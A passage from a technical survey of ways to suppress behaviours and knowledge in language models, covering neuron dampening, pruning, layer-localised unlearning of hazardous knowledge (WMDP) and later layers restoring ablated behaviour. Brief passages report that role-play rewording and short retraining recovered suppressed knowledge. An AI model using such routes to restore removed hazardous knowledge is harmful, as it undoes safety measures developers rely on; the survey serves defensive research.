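| Falcon-7B | 38.2% | 34.6% | 18.0% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Falcon-40B | 39.5% | 38.9% | 24.3% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| MPT-7B | 33.3% | 29.0% | 18.7% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| MPT-30B | 39.2% | 34.1% | 24.0% | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 37.9% | 13.1% | 21.8% | 6.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 10.3% | 17.3% | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

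AurA did much better than zeroing in the first five models, but zeroing suppressed more toxicity in Llama 2 and Mistral at slightly lower perplexity. Suau and colleagues suspect the architecture is responsible. These two models have *gated* MLPs, which multiply the outputs of two matrices. Halving both outputs leaves a quarter of the product or less when the gate's input is positive, so the strength of AurA's suppression in these models can differ a lot from what its formula specifies. However, zeroing lowered Llama 2's average score on five question-answering and common-sense tests by 4 points, while AurA left it about the same.

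Tuning a fixed factor and the number of neurons can reduce toxicity more than AurA does, but with a larger increase in perplexity. In MPT-7B, the best combination cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92, while AurA cut toxicity by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity by 0.34.

Perplexity understates the damage to the text. Human raters compared continuations from the seven models with and without AurA. On average, they judged AurA's version less toxic in 35 per cent of cases and more toxic in 14 per cent, but also less coherent in 32 per cent and more coherent in 14 per cent. For Llama 2, it was less coherent in 50 per cent of cases and more coherent in 7 per cent. Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 38.2 to 22.7 per cent. At least part of that drop is an artefact of the scoring, because the test requires an exact match and AurA made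 the answers wordier. When longer answers containing the original one counted as correct, the loss was about 9 points.

AurA suppresses only what the scoring examples cover. Suau and colleagues gave Falcon-7B-Instruct instructions designed to make it toxic. AurA reduced toxicity from 68.4 to 27.2 per cent when the instruction was to say nothing nice, but only from 76.7 to 69.7 per cent when it was to write like a combative, unethical and foolish person. They think the second drop was smaller because the toxic comments used for scoring don't necessarily represent being unethical or foolish.

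### The same formula in models that take images

In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) applied AurA's formula to models that read images as well as text. They created 2,163 pairs of toxic and harmless responses to potentially harmful images and recorded each neuron's peak activation over the image and text tokens together. They searched all three MLP matrices in every layer of the language model, which processes both kinds of token.

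They kept the threshold at 0.5. A lower threshold would amplify some neurons instead of suppressing them, because the multiplier $2(1-a)$ is greater than 1 when the AUROC $a$ is below 0.5. For example, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.4 would have its activation increased by a fifth.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmful responses fell from 46 to 3 per cent with generated images, and from 44 to 6 per cent when the images also contained hostile slogans. The model refused only 0.2 per cent of requests, so the drop did not come simply from refusals. Wang and colleagues also measured side effects. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of image understanding, fell from 25.1 to 23.4, and human ratings of its fluency fell from 7.2 to 6.9 out of 10. The paper does not report perplexity.

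The test images were new, but the prompts asked outright for offensive language, like those that had produced the toxic responses for scoring. SGM may therefore work less well on requests that draw out harmful content more subtly.

The choice of scoring examples can strongly affect the results. Wang and colleagues scored the neurons of LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone and tested the resulting factors on the same 313 cases. The rate of harmful responses was 6 per cent, the same as with SGM. But 161 responses were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 for SGM, and the model kept only 79 per cent of its original MM-Vet score, compared with 93 per cent for SGM. Measuring only harmfulness would have missed these differences.

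SGM dampened neurons at every depth, but in one of the three MLP matrices, the activations of toxicity-related neurons fell most in layers 10 to 25 of 32. It would be natural to try restricting SGM to those layers, but that version would need to be tested separately.

### Zeroing, averaging or changing part of a neuron's range

Both AurA and SGM apply a neuron's factor to every input. Since one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, this can impair how the model handles the concepts that weren't meant to be suppressed. Haider and colleagues tried to avoid this by intervening only when the neuron's activation is in the range typical of the unwanted concept. They define this range as $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ to $\mu + 2.5\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on texts with that concept. If the average is 3 and the standard deviation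 is 1, for example, the range is 0.5 to 5.5, so activations of −2 and 7 stay unchanged.

They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, which had to sort short texts into 14 categories. For each category, they changed the 30 per cent of units most active on it in the next-to-last layer. These are the increases in perplexity from a starting value of 7.0:

| Change to the activation | At every value | Only within the range |
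|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Halved | 2.9–3.7 | 0.5–0.8 |
| Replaced by its average on Wikipedia text | 7.4–8.8 | 0.4–0.7 |
| Dampened most near the concept's average | Not tested | 0.4–0.6 |

Without the range restriction, replacing activations with their average did more damage than zeroing them. This is surprising, because the average is closer to a unit's usual values than zero is. The result may be specific to residual-stream coordinates, which every later component takes as input.

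The method in the last row multiplies an activation $x$ within the range by

$$a(x) = 0.5\cdot\frac{|x-\mu|}{2.5\,\sigma}.$$

The factor is 0 at the concept's average and rises to 0.5 at the edges of the range. Haider and colleagues found that this gave the best overall balance between removing the target category and preserving the others.

Changing the units only within a range of activation values reduced the damage to other categories, but often left much of it. For one category, halving the units' activations at every value lowered accuracy by 97 points on that category and 41 points on the others. Halving them only within the range still lowered accuracy on that category by 97 points, but reduced the loss on the others to 28. With zeroing, the average loss on the other categories was 91 points without the restriction and 66 with it. The restriction can't help where two concepts produce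 similar activations. In this model, activations overlapped by more than 75 per cent in nearly a quarter of the comparisons between pairs of categories.

These experiments removed the ability to recognise topics. A behaviour such as toxicity may have a less distinctive range, particularly because the harmless text would cover every other subject.

### Pruning neurons to remove a skill

Selective pruning, the method of Pochinkov and Schoots, sets the chosen neurons to zero permanently. Most of their experiments removed the ability to write code and tried to keep the ability to predict other text. They cut 2 per cent of the neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each cut, partly because other components can take over the work of those removed. In OPT-6.7B, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35 per cent when accuracy on other text had fallen by 5 per cent, and by 80 per cent when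 accuracy on other text had fallen by 20 per cent.

They also compared MLP neurons with "attention neurons", the individual numbers an attention head produces before its output goes back into the residual stream. The table shows how many more points accuracy fell on code than on other text, at the stage of pruning where that difference was largest. A larger difference means more selective removal. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches units off.

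| Model | MLP neurons | Attention neurons | Trained with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | Yes |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | Yes |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | Yes |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | No |

MLP neurons were a better target than attention neurons in the three models trained with dropout, but there was practically no difference in Pythia, which was trained without it. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes MLP neurons more specialised. That is plausible, but Pythia was the only model without dropout, and its training data also differed from that of the others. Removing whole attention heads was less selective than removing either kind of neuron in all three models where they tried it.

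Removing 6.5 per cent of the attention neurons in GPT2-Large lowered the share of toxic comments from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent and raised perplexity from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama-2-7B, removing 0.5 per cent of the MLP neurons and 0.5 per cent of the attention neurons in one step lowered the share of toxic comments from 1.5 per cent to zero, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 33.6 to 33.0 per cent. Each test used 1,000 comments, so the 1.5 per cent represents just 15 toxic comments.

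After a second step of the same size, the Llama model's MMLU score fell to zero and its perplexity rose above 100,000. This didn't happen when the researchers pruned only attention neurons, so they suspect that the step removed a few critical MLP neurons with very large activations. Their score offers little protection against this because it is a ratio, which ignores absolute size. A neuron that averages 50 on toxic text and 40 on ordinary text scores 1.25, higher than one that averages 0.1 on both, although removing it would change the model far more. Anyone who prunes MLP neurons should therefore check general performance after every small step.

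### How much a few neurons can explain

Ranking neurons makes most sense if a small number of them produce the behaviour. Yang and colleagues tested this idea on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Earlier work had suggested that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by dampening a few toxic neurons. For each of four models, they picked the 256 MLP neurons whose output vectors were most similar to a toxicity direction. They then changed only those neurons in the model before DPO, setting them to their average activations after DPO. If the earlier explanation were complete, this should have reproduced most of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

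| Model | Toxicity score: original | With 256 neurons changed | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The rest of the effect came from small changes across the network. A little over half of all MLP neurons contributed less to the toxicity direction after DPO, while the others contributed more. When Yang and colleagues changed only the neurons that contributed less, toxicity fell further than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in Llama and Gemma. Many of these neurons had output vectors pointing away from toxicity, and DPO had increased their activations. AurA only shrinks activations towards zero, so it can't reproduce the increases in activations that were already positive.

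The experiment shows that a method can reduce toxicity a great deal while hardly changing the neurons that look most toxic. The low percentages are not an upper limit on how much neuron suppression can reduce toxicity, because the 256 neurons received only the small changes that DPO had made to them. Zeroing them might have reduced toxicity much more, and AurA acts on far more than 256 neurons.

Yang and colleagues then changed the activations of 55 per cent of the MLP neurons directly, without any training. They raised or lowered each activation by 1 per cent, depending on which direction reduced toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO, and perplexity barely changed. However, the model's score for reproducing the exact words of Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

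If toxicity is this widely distributed, restricting suppression to a few layers may leave much of it in place. Leaving out the earliest layers might make little difference, because DPO's net effect was negligible in about the first ten layers and tended to grow with depth. But Yang and colleagues measured every layer against a toxicity direction taken from the last layer, which may partly explain why the later layers seemed to matter more.

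## Changing weights in selected layers only

Dampening and pruning only shrink a neuron's existing contribution, whereas further training can raise or lower weights. Developers can confine this training to a few layers by *freezing* the others, which means keeping their weights unchanged. Most research on this approach concerns *unlearning*, the removal of chosen knowledge, such as facts about a person or information useful for making weapons.

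A weight change is part of every copy of the model, whereas anyone who has the model's files can leave out the step that adds a steering vector. Training can also teach the model to handle the forget set and the retain set differently, while a plain steering vector shifts activations in the same way for every input. However, training takes more computation, and adjusting the strength of the change afterwards may mean training again.

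Freezing a layer fixes its weights but not its activity, because its input still changes when training alters an earlier layer.

### RMU and the convention of editing early layers

The convention of removing hazardous knowledge about a quarter of the way through a network comes from *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU). Li et al. (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU trains the model to replace its activations on hazardous text with a meaningless vector, while keeping its activations on other text as they were:

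$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h_l(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h_l(x) - h_l^{\text{orig}}(x)\|^2.$$

Here $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts.

The method requires choosing both the layer $l$ at which to measure the loss and the layers whose weights to change. Weights after layer $l$ can't affect $h_l$, so training on this loss doesn't change them, but freezing earlier layers is optional. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which used a different target vector, reports that changing only layers $l-2$, $l-1$ and $l$ was sufficient. This saved enough memory to apply the method to a 34-billion-parameter model. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the two choices separately.

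Applying RMU at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, lowered accuracy from 63.7 to 28.8 per cent on the biology questions and from 43.5 to 28.8 per cent on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1 to 56.8 per cent. Three rival methods removed less of the hazardous knowledge and lowered MMLU accuracy by 7 to 17 points.

Later researchers often reused RMU's choice of layer along with the method. *REVS* (2024) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B and GPT-J-6B as a baseline, with the loss at layer 7 and changes to layers 5 to 7 in both models. Its hyperparameter search covered the learning rate, the length of training and both coefficients, but not the layer. KUDA's layers, 6 to 9 in Zephyr-7B, were chosen by causal tracing and trial and error, which gives the convention some independent support.

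### What later tests of the layer found

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, ran RMU on Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31, with $c$ fixed at 6.5. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31, largely because $c$ was the same for every layer. At the early layers, activations on hazardous text were shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them towards the target. At the later layers they were already longer than 6.5, their length stayed the same, and the loss did not converge.

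The fixed $c$ raises the problem of raw units again, so Dang and colleagues made the target's length a multiple of the activation's own length, replacing $c$ with $\beta\,\|h_l^{\text{orig}}(x)\|$. With $\beta = 5$, this lowered accuracy over layers 11 to 31 by 15.6 points more than ordinary RMU did on biology and by 9.6 points more on cybersecurity. The early layers' advantage was therefore partly due to the fixed $c$.

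The adaptive version also removed more knowledge at layer 7, cutting biology accuracy to 23.7 per cent, but it lowered MMLU to 55.0. Some of the gain may come from a stronger intervention. A fair comparison of layers would tune $\beta$ at each one under the same limit on MMLU loss.

Other tests differ on the best depth. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared RMU at the 11th, 22nd and 33rd layers. Training was unstable at the 33rd, and results at both the 11th and 33rd depended heavily on $c$, so the paper recommends the 22nd as a default. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) searched within layers 3–17 of Llama-3-8B and selected layer 3. Most combinations of settings either had no effect on the model or seriously damaged it. Together, these results are stronger evidence against using the last layers than for using any particular early layer.

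Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, also chose layer 3. They tested layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 of gemma-2b-it, a 26-layer model, by steering with 10, 50 or 100 SAE features while the model ran. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell most at layer 3, and the effect shrank with depth. They then trained MLP weights in layers 1 to 3. They used SAE features to choose the target vector and to limit the directions in which the weights could move.

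The table compares the proposed method, SSPU, with steering and with three other ways of training the same weights. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the forget set worse, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Cybersecurity (to forget) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
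| Steering, strength 200 | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Steering, strength 500 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.1 | 50.9 | 46.4 | 0.8 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 52.4 | 41.6 | 0.8 |
| RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 |

RMU and the stronger steering removed the same amount of knowledge, but RMU kept nearly all of the model's general ability, while steering reduced its MMLU score to the level of guessing. The steering used one SAE feature at a very high strength, so a more careful version might do better. Rewording the questions as role-play, stories or hypothetical cases raised accuracy under the weaker steering to between 33 and 42 per cent, while accuracy under SSPU stayed at 25 per cent or below.

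Gradient ascent and NPO almost destroyed the model's ability to solve GSM8K mathematics problems, although both changed only layers 1 to 3. Freezing the other 23 layers did not protect this ability, which depended on the output of the three changed layers.

The evidence for choosing layer 3 is weak. The six-layer test measured only forgetting, and steering at that layer was later found to severely damage the model's other abilities, so the fall in cybersecurity accuracy may reflect general damage. Wang and colleagues also made this comparison by steering, so it doesn't show whether training the weights would work best at the same depth.

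### Choosing layers by their gradients

A gradient gives the direction in weight space that increases a loss fastest, and its length gives the rate of increase. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss for one layer's weights $\theta_l$. If $g_f$ is long, small changes to the layer have a large effect on the knowledge to be removed.

Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, use both gradients to choose one layer. Their method, SLUG, computes

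$$\text{importance}(l) = \frac{\|g_f\|}{\|\theta_l\|}, \qquad \text{alignment}(l) = \cos(g_f, g_r),$$

and looks for high importance with low alignment. It discards any layer that another layer beats on both measures. For example, a layer with importance 0.3 and alignment 0.2 drops out if another has 0.4 and 0.1, but a third with 0.5 and 0.3 stays in. SLUG then moves the chosen layer's weights along the original forget gradient, without recomputing it, and finds the size of the step in ten rounds of binary search.

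Cai and colleagues tested SLUG on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on image generators, and on a vision-language model in which they changed the image encoder. None of this involved changing a large language model's own layers. These are the results of removing a celebrity's identity from CLIP, as accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Target identity | General images (ImageNet) | Celebrities (CelebA) |
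|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.1 | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Gradient ascent on the whole model, higher learning rate | 0.0 | 35.9 | 24.9 |
| Gradient ascent on the whole model, lower learning rate | 0.0 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| The same, with training on the retain set | 2.7 | 60.1 | 55.2 |
| SLUG, one layer | 0.0 | 60.0 | 58.3 |

SLUG beat the rival methods by 3 to 4 points at recognising celebrities, the knowledge most similar to what it removed. On general images, the rival methods did just as well at the lower of their two learning rates. SLUG also tuned its step size on a small part of the test set, while the table reports the rival methods at two fixed learning rates, so the gain on celebrities may not all come from choosing one layer.

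For language models, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, propose FOM-UL, which scores each layer by

$$\mathrm{Sig}(l) = \frac{\|g_f\|}{\|g_r\| + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. It freezes every layer whose score is below a threshold and trains the highest-scoring of the rest. If the model still reproduces too much of the forget set, FOM-UL adds the next layer in the ranking and continues. The number of layers thus depends on how hard the knowledge is to remove.

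Ranjan and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. The figures below are for Llama-3.2-1B on a scale of 0 to 100. Leakage measures the distance from a model retrained without the forget set, so 0 is best.

| Method | Memorisation (lower is better) | Leakage (closer to 0 is better) | Retained utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.0 | 88.0 | 29.0 |
| Gradient ascent and retain training, whole model | 42.4 | 48.8 | 20.7 |
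| SURE with gradient ascent | 20.8 | 42.4 | 19.8 |
| FOM-UL with gradient ascent | 29.6 | 29.2 | 24.2 |

FOM-UL did better than training the whole model on all three measures, and GPT-2 and Gemma-3-1B gave similar results. SURE, an earlier method designed to survive rounding of the weights, removed more memorised text but kept less utility. FOM-UL's training rule also includes a term that pushes the model away from its original outputs, so its lead over whole-model training may not be entirely due to the choice of layers.

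Ranjan and colleagues give another reason to concentrate changes in a few layers. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory (*quantisation*), and rounding can cancel a small update. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, moving one from 0.32 to 0.34 has no effect, because both values round to 0.3, but moving it to 0.36 changes the rounded value to 0.4. A few large changes should therefore survive rounding better than many small ones. In their tests, FOM-UL kept its advantage over competing methods with 8-bit and 4-bit weights.

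SLUG and FOM-UL each capture part of the same trade-off. Suppose training raises the forget loss by a small step along $g_f$. The increase in the retain loss for each unit of forgetting is then approximately

$$\frac{\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}}{\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}} \approx \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_f\|^2} = \frac{\text{alignment}(l)}{\mathrm{Sig}(l)}.$$

In an invented example, the forget and retain gradients at layer A both have length 4 and are perpendicular. At layer B, the forget gradient has length 2, the retain gradient has length 1, and their cosine is 0.9. FOM-UL scores B higher, at 2 against 1. But the ratio above is 0 for A and 0.45 for B, so a small change at A should do less damage. Using both the lengths and the angle therefore seems preferable, at least for small steps. *MemFlex*, the method in *To Forget or Not?* (2024), had already done this for language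 models by training only the regions where the forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain gradient.

These scores describe the model before training, and the gradients change as the weights do. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that gradient-based methods were relatively good at identifying components that would still matter after the update, though they found only some of them.

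Freezing is also an all-or-nothing choice. Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, instead scale each layer's updates by a stability weight,

$$\nu_l = \sigma\big(d_1(4-\xi_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(d_2(\xi_l-2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $d_1$ and $d_2$ set how sharp the limits are, and $\xi_l$ describes how the largest eigenvalues computed from the layer's weight matrix are distributed. Values of $\xi_l$ between 2 and 4 supposedly indicate a stable layer. With $d_1 = d_2 = 1$, a layer at 3 gets a weight of 0.53 and one at 6 gets 0.12. Since $\nu_l$ depends only on the weights, it can protect fragile layers but can't locate the knowledge. The method relies on forget-set gradients for that.

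### Above-average task energy

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*, choose layers by how much training on the forget set would change them. They fine-tune the model on the forget set and record the change in each layer's weights as a matrix $T_l$. They do the same for the retain set, then remove from $T_l$ everything that lies along the retain set's directions and subtract what is left:

$$W_l \leftarrow W_l - (I - P_l)\,T_l,$$

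where $P_l$ projects onto the retain set's directions. (The method's name comes from QR decomposition, a fast way of finding these directions.) The layer-localised version makes this change only where a layer's share of the total, its *task energy*, is at least average:

$$E_l = \frac{\|T_l\|_F}{\sum_j \|T_j\|_F} \ge \frac{1}{L},$$

with $\|T_l\|_F$ the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries and $L$ the number of candidate layers.

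Suppose four layers have norms of 6, 2, 1 and 1. The total is 10, so their shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The threshold is 1/4 = 0.25, so only the first layer changes.

The rule selects some layers over others even when the knowledge is spread almost evenly. Norms of 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9 give shares of 0.255, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.245, so it would change three layers and freeze the fourth, whose norm is barely lower. It also computes the shares before removing what the forget and retain sets have in common. If nearly all of the first layer's norm of 6 were shared with the retain set, the method would choose that layer and then hardly change it.

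Lizzo and Heck compared the two versions on arithmetic in Llama-3-70B and on speaker identification in two speech models. In the speech tests, they tried to make the models forget either particular recordings or whole speakers. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent before the change, after changing all layers, and after changing only the selected ones.

| Test | To forget: before, all, selected | To retain: before, all, selected |
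|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Llama-3-70B (retaining MATH) | 99.5, 81.3, 20.3 | 50.5, 47.5, 48.1 |
| Recordings, Qwen3-Omni | 94.4, 52.5, 15.7 | 93.7, 84.6, 86.3 |
| Speakers, Qwen3-Omni | 87.1, 19.3, 16.4 | 87.4, 81.9, 83.3 |
| Recordings, HuBERT | 84.4, 40.9, 16.7 | 83.7, 73.1, 69.6 |
| Speakers, HuBERT | 73.1, 11.4, 11.3 | 73.4, 70.9, 69.4 |

Changing fewer layers produced more forgetting in every row, by a wide margin in three. Retained accuracy improved in Llama and Qwen3-Omni but fell by 1.5 to 3.5 points in HuBERT. On TOFU, both versions passed the benchmark's test of forgetting, and the localised one kept slightly more utility (0.612 against 0.594; the original model scored 0.623).

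Lizzo and Heck attribute this to knowledge being concentrated in a few layers. That would explain why leaving the other layers unchanged does little harm, but not why it makes the model forget so much more. Changing all layers left arithmetic accuracy at 81 per cent, while changing only some left it at 20 per cent, so the changes to the remaining layers must have restored most of the ability. Yi and colleagues saw something similar when subtracting a toxicity vector at two extra layers made Llama more toxic. The comparisons here are with changing every layer, so they don't show whether changing an equal number of randomly chosen layers would give the same benefit.

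The arithmetic result is also odd because MATH accuracy hardly fell, even though solving MATH's competition problems usually requires arithmetic. The model may have lost the ability to answer questions in the arithmetic test's format more than the ability to calculate.

### Selected layers against random ones

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes a controlled study in which changing randomly selected regions of the weights worked as well as changing the regions that localisation methods picked. If that holds generally, most of the benefit of localisation methods comes from changing fewer weights.

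*Where Identity Lives* (2026) found the opposite when removing identities from models that read images and text. Training only the MLPs with the strongest causal-tracing effects made the model forget much of the target knowledge while retaining most of the rest. Training MLPs in the middle of the ranking removed too little. Training the lowest-ranked or randomly chosen layers removed the identities, but the model's other knowledge collapsed as well. Training attention barely reduced the target knowledge, even though attention also had a strong tracing effect.

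Such disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. As *LACUNA* (2026) points out, comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree. LACUNA instead trains knowledge into parameters chosen in advance, so researchers can check whether an unlearning method finds them.

### Deciding the location during training

Developers can also choose the location in advance for knowledge they expect to remove. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of the network each piece of training text can change. In its simplest form, the method replaces an activation $a$ with

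$$\tilde a = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the gradient. The value of $\tilde a$ is therefore always $a$, and the model computes its output as usual. But the gradient through this point is multiplied by $m$, so $m = 0$ prevents the text from teaching the network anything through it.

For unlearning, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to chosen layers, route updates from the unwanted text to those neurons throughout training, and then delete them. A short round of training on other text repairs some of the damage from the deletion. Because the developer chooses the layers before training, there is no need to search for them afterwards.

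Researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology papers and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion alone was not selective. They then trained the model for 32 steps on general text and, to test whether the knowledge would return, for 20 steps on two of the biology papers. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on biology and 0.032 above it on general text, equivalent to perplexity increases of about 20 and 3 per cent.

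The biology result barely changed when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the chosen neurons had learned more than those words. The researchers call this *absorption*. Once the chosen neurons help to predict labelled text, they also help to predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error to train the rest of the network. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, this made routing more effective than filtering out the labelled stories whenever some of the unwanted stories had no label, though the model got worse at predicting the other stories.

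A known location is not necessarily a good one. Cloud and colleagues report that results are sensitive to the choice of region, text and mask values. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to confine repeated training text to certain MLP neurons in every layer. Even before those neurons were removed, the model was worse than an ordinary one, and removing them did more harm as training continued. The rest of the network had apparently come to depend on them.

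Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, address this dependence by switching off the reserved parts whenever the model trains on text labelled as safe, so that it learns to work without them. They also block updates to weights directly, which interferes less with the rest of training. Their method reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer, such as 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons and one of 32 heads per layer in one small model.

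In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, reserving part of the network for biology and then removing that part gave a better balance between forgetting and retention than filtering out biology articles. Learning general knowledge took about 6 per cent more computation. Retraining the model to its original level on biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU. Spreading the reserved part over all layers also confined the knowledge better than the original method, which used only a few. Developers who can choose where a model stores knowledge may therefore do better to use a thin slice of every layer than a few whole layers.

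*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to existing *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. During further training, hazardous text can update only the router and a designated group of experts. On general text, the router can choose only the original experts. Attention and the other shared weights stay frozen. The aim is to move the hazardous knowledge into the designated experts, which developers can then remove. The original experts already hold this knowledge too, and the method relies on them losing it as they train on general text.

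## How the rest of the network can restore a suppressed behaviour

Suppressing a behaviour at one layer doesn't guarantee that it stays out of the output, because later layers still run and can restore it. In the toy model with two blocks, the second block restored the behaviour after the first removal. Something similar can happen in real networks within a single run, without any change to the weights. Further training can also rebuild a behaviour through parts of the network that the suppression didn't change.

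### Compensation by later layers

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete played. To ablate an attention layer, they replaced its output with its output on a different prompt. They compared two measures of the layer's importance, both based on the score of the model's preferred next token. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to that score, and the *total effect* is how far the score falls after the ablation, when later layers can respond.

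Ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information, so the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. "The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found that it was smaller for most prompts and layers. In the examples examined closely, a later attention layer (layer 20) added more to the leading token's score than it had before the ablation. The late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. The paper named the attention layer's compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

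The compensation is the sum of these changes in all the later layers:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{k>l}\big(d_k^{\text{ablated}} - d_k^{\text{normal}}\big),$$

where $l$ is the ablated layer and $d_k$ is the direct effect of layer $k$. (For an ablated attention part, the sum also includes the MLP in the same layer.) Here is an invented example:

| Component | Normal contribution | After ablation | Change |
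|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | 4.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| Later attention layer | 1.0 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Late MLPs | −2.0 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 1.8 | −1.2 |

Suppose an ablation removes 4 points from a score, but changes in later layers restore 2.8 of them, so the score falls by only 1.2. That is a 70 per cent recovery, about the share McGrath and colleagues found in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. The size of the compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92 per cent of its variance. By that depth, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs.

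Earlier researchers had seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout caused it. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Compensation makes a single-layer ablation sweep underestimate some of the layers that matter most. It may partly explain why Lad and colleagues could delete middle layers with so little harm. It also hides the components that do the compensating. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, eight of which researchers had already identified as backups for three primary heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model, and the backups barely stood out (an AUROC of 0.60). When it ranked them by how much their importance grew after the primary heads were ablated, the AUROC was 0.94. Anyone who suppresses a behaviour by ablating heads or neurons should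 therefore rescore the remaining ones after the first ablation.

### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already counteracting it, and that the ablation only removes what they were counteracting. The word "compensation" suggests instead that these components switch on when others fail.

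They studied four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to say whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the correct answer. Every statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it claimed, so one of the two was true and the other false. If a main neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, the researchers set it to

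$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}.$$

The *dose*, $\lambda$, sets the neuron's value. At $\lambda = 1$, the neuron has its normal value. At 0, its value is halfway between those for the two statements and carries no information about which is true. At −1, it has the value for the partner statement, so it signals the wrong answer.

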